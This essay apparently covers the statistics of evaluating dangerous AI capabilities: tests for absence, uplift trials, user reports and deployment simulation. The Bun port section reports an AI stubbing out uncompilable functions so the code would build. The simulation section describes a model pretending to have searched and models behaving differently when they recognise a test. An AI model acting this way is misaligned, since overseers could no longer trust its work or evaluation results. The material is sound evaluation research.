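Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate. They accept about a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent if the true rate is 5%, and about a 10% chance of failing to establish absence if it is 1%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, while each success multiplies it by 5. The evaluators declare the capability absent if the ratio falls to 1/18, and stop trying to show that it is absent if the ratio rises to 9.5.

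An unbroken run of failures would end this test after 71 attempts, and each success would add about 39 attempts. Two successes in the first 25 attempts would end it with the opposite conclusion. For a model with a 1% success rate, the test would take about 100 attempts on average, compared with 153 in the fixed test with similar power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is absent, which matters when each attempt takes millions of tokens.

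### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. If they run ten independent tests with a 5% chance of error each, the chance of at least one error is about 40%, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes. In a test for absence, an error means declaring that a model lacks a capability it has.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of ten tests must meet a 0.5% standard instead of 5%. For a 5% success rate, each capability then needs 104 failures instead of 59. The Simes correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the strongest with 0.5%, the second with 1%, and so on. It is easier to satisfy, but by itself it shows only that at least one of the capabilities is absent, not which one.

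Evaluators need to correct for multiple testing if they publish a separate verdict on each of the ten capabilities, but not if they claim only that all ten are absent. That single claim is wrong only if at least one capability is present, and the test for that capability already limits the chance of missing it to 5%. However, requiring all ten tests to establish absence reduces power. If each test has a 90% chance of establishing a true absence, all ten will do so only 35% of the time.

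Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. They discuss experiments that look for uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that people gain from a model, where a stricter standard makes it harder to report a danger. Their warning is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who discuss tests that assume the capability is present. In those tests, a stricter standard makes it harder to report safety.

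### A trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of the kind that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked on harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers enabled.

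The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not show that language models give novices no uplift. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

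The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power. At the 6.6% rate they observed without models, they calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12%, and tripling them to about 17%.

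The table applies the rule for a failed test to these figures to show how much the result should change anyone's mind. It starts from a 50% probability of the stated uplift, with no effect as the only alternative. The middle column uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The last column also uses how the nine successes were divided between the groups.

| Uplift under consideration | Probability after a nonsignificant result | Probability after the actual counts |
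|---|---|---|
| Doubled odds of completion | 40% | 30% |
| Tripled odds of completion | 22% | 14% |

Slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them, so the counts are more informative than the verdict alone. They are fair evidence against a tripling of the odds of success and weak evidence against a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is for a hypothetical further task, not the main outcome, and the two intervals have the same upper end only by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability, or odds of about six to one, that the models help with a typical task. It assumes that results on one task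 are informative about the others, and it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Even so, reporting only that the main difference was "not significant" would leave out this evidence favouring some uplift.

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The steps are strongly correlated, because a participant who gives up early misses every later step, so this is weaker evidence than 21 leads in 22 independent comparisons would be. Instead of treating each step separately, Hong and colleagues compared how far each participant got on each task. The probability that the models helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

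Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the difference would not have met it. This is the danger Vaccaro and colleagues warn about, although one result of this size among several tests could also be luck.

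### What an equivalence test would require

To conclude that a model gives no important uplift, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and check whether the data exclude anything larger. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range that counts as equivalent. If researchers are only concerned about uplift, the upper test is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend running an equivalence test on every nonsignificant result and designing studies with 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern.

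The verdict depends on the margin, which is the size of uplift the trial must rule out. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial by Hong and colleagues excludes that for its main outcome, because the interval ends at 2.62, but it does not exclude a 1.5-fold uplift. The verdict also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. The same data exclude an improvement of more than about 7 percentage points, so the trial would meet a 10-point margin despite failing to meet a 1.5-fold one. A government worried about a handful of skilled attackers might care about the ratio, whereas one worried about thousands of novices might care more about the difference in percentage points.

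A trial needs more participants to rule out a smaller uplift. If 6.6% of people complete the tasks with or without a model, researchers who want 95% power would need roughly 120 people in each group to exclude a fivefold uplift, 640 to exclude a twofold one and 1,900 to exclude a 1.5-fold one. With an easier task that half the participants could complete without help, about 130 in each group would be enough to exclude a 1.5-fold uplift. But an easier task would cover less of what the trial is meant to test, and success at it may be poor evidence about the full sequence.

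*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that support medical decisions, classifies results as pass, fail or inconclusive. A result is inconclusive when its confidence interval includes the threshold. By that rule, the biology trial passes with a fivefold threshold but is inconclusive with a 1.5-fold one. A report of "no significant difference" would not show this.

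## When users report a capability that no benchmark measured

Once a developer releases a model, people use it for tasks that no evaluator chose, and some users report that it did something nobody had seen a model do. Deployment reports, which are accounts of what a model did in real use, can reveal capabilities that no benchmark covers. But they come without a fixed task, a marking scheme or a count of failures, so evaluators have to reconstruct these before they can weigh a report against a failed test.

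### From an anecdote to evidence

Evaluators should first collect the model version, the prompts, the tools, the full output and a record of everything people did along the way. A screenshot of a correct answer leaves out any hints that led to it. They should then check the result by a method that doesn't depend on the person who reported it, such as running the code or asking a specialist who hasn't read the model's explanation.

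A correct result may be due to the model, the people, the tools or the material that the model retrieved. Evaluators can test how much each contributed by removing one at a time. For example, if a chemist reports that a model planned a difficult synthesis, evaluators could repeat the task without her hints, and then without the search tool. If the model fails without the hints, her report is evidence about what a chemist can do with the model, which matters for claims about expert users but much less for claims about novices.

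Anyone weighing a user's report also needs to ask how many attempts went unreported. Suppose 50 people give a model the same task. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them gets a success, and people who succeed are the most likely to post about it. If it succeeds half the time, at least one success is practically certain. A single report is almost as likely from a model that rarely succeeds as from one that often does. One verified success shows that the model can do the task, but the model may still succeed only rarely.

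Mistaken reports also become more likely as more users try a model. In an earlier example, a capable model passed a planned test 20% of the time and an incapable one 2% of the time, so a pass raised the probability of the capability from 50% to 91%. Now suppose that 50 users try independently, and evaluators learn only that at least one of them claims success. With an incapable model, this would happen 64% of the time, so the claim raises the probability only to 61%. If a check exposes 95% of false successes and confirms every real one, a claim that survives the check raises the probability to about 95%.

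Evaluators should next try to reproduce the result, fixing the number of new attempts in advance. They should leave the original success out of the count, since they heard about it only because the model succeeded. If the model fails 20 independent new attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 14%. If the original success was real, the model can still do the task at least sometimes, but there is now some evidence that it succeeds in fewer than 15% of attempts.

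Only then can evaluators say what the report implies about a benchmark that seemed to show the capability was absent.

| What the follow-up finds | What was wrong with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| The task belongs to a part of the task family that the benchmark never tested | It lacked coverage, though its scores may be right for the parts it did test |
| The model fails the benchmark's own tasks as originally run, but succeeds with the user's prompt, tools or budget | It elicited the capability poorly |
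| The result was wrong, the user supplied the decisive step, or the model succeeds less often than the claim's threshold | Nothing that this report reveals |

To tell the first row from the second, evaluators have to rerun the benchmark with the user's set-up. Sometimes both apply.

### Chess in 2023

In September 2023, users reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, played chess well, although OpenAI's chat models had seemed poor at the game. The instruct model continued text instead of holding a conversation. Users gave it the moves of an unfinished game in standard notation, and it wrote the next one. Later games against chess programs supported the reports. The model seemed to play about as well as a good club player, but it made an illegal move in some games.

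Chess ability is unusually easy to check because any chess program can check whether a move is legal and rate how good it is. Luck is also unlikely to explain a long game of legal moves. A model with no chess skill that chose a legal move half the time would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only about one game in a trillion, so even thousands of users trying repeatedly would not produce such a game by chance. Memorization is a more serious alternative explanation, since published games are common in training data, but a user can test for it by playing odd moves that soon lead to a position no published game contains.

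The earlier impression of OpenAI's models in general came from poor elicitation, because people had tried the wrong models or the wrong kind of prompt. The reports were only indirect evidence about any one named chat model, since the instruct model was a different one, but they were a good reason for evaluators to try the same notation on the chat model. If it then played well, the prompt had been the problem. If it didn't, chat training might have weakened the skill or merely hidden it, and further training could help evaluators tell which.

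### Half a million lines in 11 days

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported a much larger project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A port is a rewrite meant to behave just like the original. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the work took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

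The evidence that the port works is strong. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Sumner gives totals for three systems, and the tests make more than a million checks on each. He merged the port after the whole suite passed on all six platforms Bun supports, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June.

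The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the port broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a step that updated the development server was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step was left out too.

It is harder to divide the credit between Sumner and Claude. Before porting began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days, and when something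 went wrong he had Claude change the process.

Two of these interventions show how much the supervision mattered. About two minutes into the main run, the instances began undoing each other's work with commands for managing shared files, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He added a rule telling the reviewing instances to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses that the job took more than a single prompt.

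Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 working hours each. This doesn't show that Fable 5 can complete a 6,000-hour task, because the work was split into much smaller tasks. It comes to about four hours for each of the 1,448 files, and each instance had the original code and a guide to follow. Fitting the pieces together was difficult, since the first attempt to compile them revealed about 16,000 errors. But Sumner used software that split those errors into batches and gave them to separate instances.

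The report therefore shows that Fable 5 could port a program of this size with an expert supervising and about $165,000 of computing (Sumner's figure, at Anthropic's public prices). It is weak evidence about long tasks that a model does unaided. Porting also suits a model unusually well because the original program is a complete specification and the tests give constant feedback, neither of which is available to someone designing a new product.

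To test the stronger claim, evaluators could give the model the same code, tests and budget, start it once and not intervene. Five such runs would cost about $825,000. For newer models, evaluators would need a different program, because those models may have seen the finished Rust version in training. Smaller programs would be cheaper to port, but success with them would be weaker evidence that the model can complete long tasks.

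It is also unclear how many similar projects failed, so the success rate is unknown, although this doesn't weaken the evidence that the Bun port succeeded. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* quotes Sumner as saying on 9 May, when 99.8% of the tests were passing, that there was a "very high chance" all the code would be thrown out. Because he spoke publicly before committing to the port, readers could have learned of it even if he had abandoned it. But most of it already worked by then, and teams whose ports failed early had little reason to say anything.

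No benchmark score contradicts Sumner's report, since even METR's suite has very few tasks longer than 16 hours. The report mainly implies that benchmarks didn't cover large, supervised projects that someone can divide into parts.

### Who found the enzymes?

A dispute over a biological finding in September 2026 concerns a contribution that may have reached the model without anyone noticing, unlike the engineer's contribution to the Bun port, which everyone can see. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a long row of repeated DNA lies beside the enzyme's gene. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like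 repeats* (2026), Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

Scripps News reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent then noticed tandem repeats in the DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA sequence directly. A conventional search program would look only for features specified in advance.

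Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022. He had not published the work but had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

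Mestre's account raises the questions of whether his group was first and whether Claude worked independently. There is good evidence that his group was first, since a bioengineer in California told reporters that he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. But if Claude found the same thing without help, it still showed the capability, just as a student who independently proves an old theorem has still proved it. The capability is in doubt only if Mestre's findings reached the model, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that they did.

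Information about the enzymes could also have reached the model by routes other than user conversations. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* mentions a 2021 paper that had described one of the enzymes and the DNA beside it, though the claimed advance is recognising the repeats and linking them to a neighbouring gene. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent in 2023 on a group of enzymes that included the ones he found, and a model could have learned from the filing if its text was public. Anthropic's scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes, but did not publish their exact prompts.

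Mestre was also struck that the agents retrieved data from a 2022 experiment to show that the virus makes RNA from the repeats, because his group had used the same data a year earlier. He accepts that this could be a coincidence, since people in the field tend to do similar things. The evidence of a leak would be stronger if the agents had repeated an arbitrary choice or a mistake of his.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a possible leak matters. Suppose a model able to make such a finding unaided does so in 60% of searches, while a model without that ability produces the finding in 2% of searches if there was no leak and 50% if there was. Suppose also that the probability of the capability was 50% before the finding. The finding raises that probability to 96% if the chance of a leak is 1%, but only to 79% if the chance is 30%. Readers who trust Anthropic's denial can therefore end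 up more confident in the capability than readers who don't, though both should think it more likely than before.

Publishing the prompts and full transcripts would help outsiders see what the agents were given, but not what they had learned in training. A new test could avoid this problem by using biologists' unpublished findings, never shared with an AI system, as an answer key. The biologists could give the agents databases that contain the biological systems they found among many ordinary genes. The agents' false alarms would matter as much as their hits, because a search that flags enough oddities will eventually include a real discovery.

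Even if Claude worked independently, it supplied only part of the discovery. According to Diario TI, scientists set the goal, prepared the samples, ran the laboratory experiments and made the final interpretation. Nobody yet knows what the discovered system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The finding supports the claim that Claude can notice an unusual pattern in a very large collection of DNA and gather evidence about it, but not that it can discover a gene-editing tool by itself.

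### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment reports arrive only after people have the model, which is too late to prevent harm from a dangerous capability. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to get some of this evidence before release. In their method, deployment simulation, they take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off at a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers use the share of bad replies as a forecast for the new model, and after release they grade real traffic the same way to check the forecast.

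The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. The comparison is limited to disallowed content because the standard tests cover only that. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the two percentages without this restriction. Across all categories of misbehaviour, the simulation was correct 84% of the time for changes of at least the same size.

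Predicting how often misbehaviour would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, such as how tools respond, and say they have since fixed one of the main causes.

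When a model may behave differently under evaluation, simulated conversations are more likely than standard tests to show what it would do in ordinary use, because they are harder to recognize as tests. A GPT-5.2 detector labeled at least 98.9% of the standard test records as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

But it measures behaviour in past traffic, where a new capability may rarely appear because people ask for what they think a model can do. Someone who found in 2025 that models couldn't port a large program would have stopped asking, so replaying their conversations in 2026 would not reveal that a new model can. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in a model's capabilities or tools.

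The replay also stops after one reply, and the main study excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and conversations with file attachments. It therefore could not have captured a project like the Bun port, which took thousands of steps. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, another model simulated the tools' responses. When it had access to the original session, the right version of the code and past tool responses, a detector could do no better than guess which responses were real. This makes longer simulations more plausible, but a simulator that relies on past sessions will have fewer relevant examples when a new model tries something new.

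Random samples are also likely to miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. An equally rare success is just as likely to be missed, and graders would not notice it in the sample because they look for misbehaviour. A developer could adapt the method by collecting requests that the previous model failed at and grading the new model's answers for success. This would test tasks that people wanted done, but not tasks that nobody thought to request.

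Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's private logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. WildChat is also even less likely than recent private data to contain requests suited to a model released in 2026.

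### When silence among users counts

When a model has been public for months and nobody has reported a capability, people often conclude that it lacks it. This treats users' silence as a failed test, and like any test it has a sensitivity. If N users have the model, a share t of them try the task, a share s of those succeed and a share r of the successful ones report it, then the expected number of reports is

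expected reports = N × t × s × r

Suppose that a million people use a model and 1 in 100,000 of them, or ten people, try the task. If the model has the capability and 5% of those ten succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.5. If 10% of successful users report it, the expected number of reports is 0.05. When users act independently, the chance of no reports is about exp(−0.05), or 95%. A model without the capability would also produce no reports, so their absence lowers a 50% probability of the capability only to 49%.

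The table varies the number of users who try and the share who report, keeping the success rate at 5% and assuming that nobody reports a false success.

| Users who try | Share of successes reported | Expected reports | Chance of silence if the model has the capability | Probability after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 95% | 49% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.5 | 61% | 38% |
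| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If a capable model would be expected to generate about three user reports, the chance of hearing none is only 5%, so silence is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Silence can therefore be informative about capabilities that many people want, would recognise and like to talk about. For example, if a popular model could reliably pick winning lottery numbers, we would have heard about it. Silence is very weak evidence when the task needs rare equipment or specialist knowledge, however many people use the model for other things. In the second row of the table, only ten people tried the task, so silence would be weak evidence even if every success were reported.

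Users are also less independent than the formula assumes. They may all use the model through the same app, with the same tools and token limit, and so fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that every user lacks a scaffold the task needs, silence cannot lower a 50% probability of the capability below one third, even with a billion users. The formula also leaves out time. Silence in the first week after release is weaker evidence than silence after a year, because people need time to try things, check them and write them up.

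An absence of reports is more informative when evaluators have invited people to try the task. Suppose 200 skilled users each try it once, a model with the capability would succeed in 5% of attempts, and 90% of successful users would report back. Evaluators would then expect nine reports if the model had the capability, so receiving none would be very surprising. Evaluators should also ask participants to report failures, so that they know how many people actually tried.

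Users may have strong reasons not to report dangerous capabilities. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network is unlikely to announce it, so r, the chance that a success gets reported, is close to zero and a lack of reports is almost no evidence. A developer can search its own logs instead. But if ten users try and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, a search that finds 80% of successes would still find only 0.4 on average, and would find none about two-thirds of the time. If the model's weights are public, people can run it on their own computers, which leaves the developer no logs to search.
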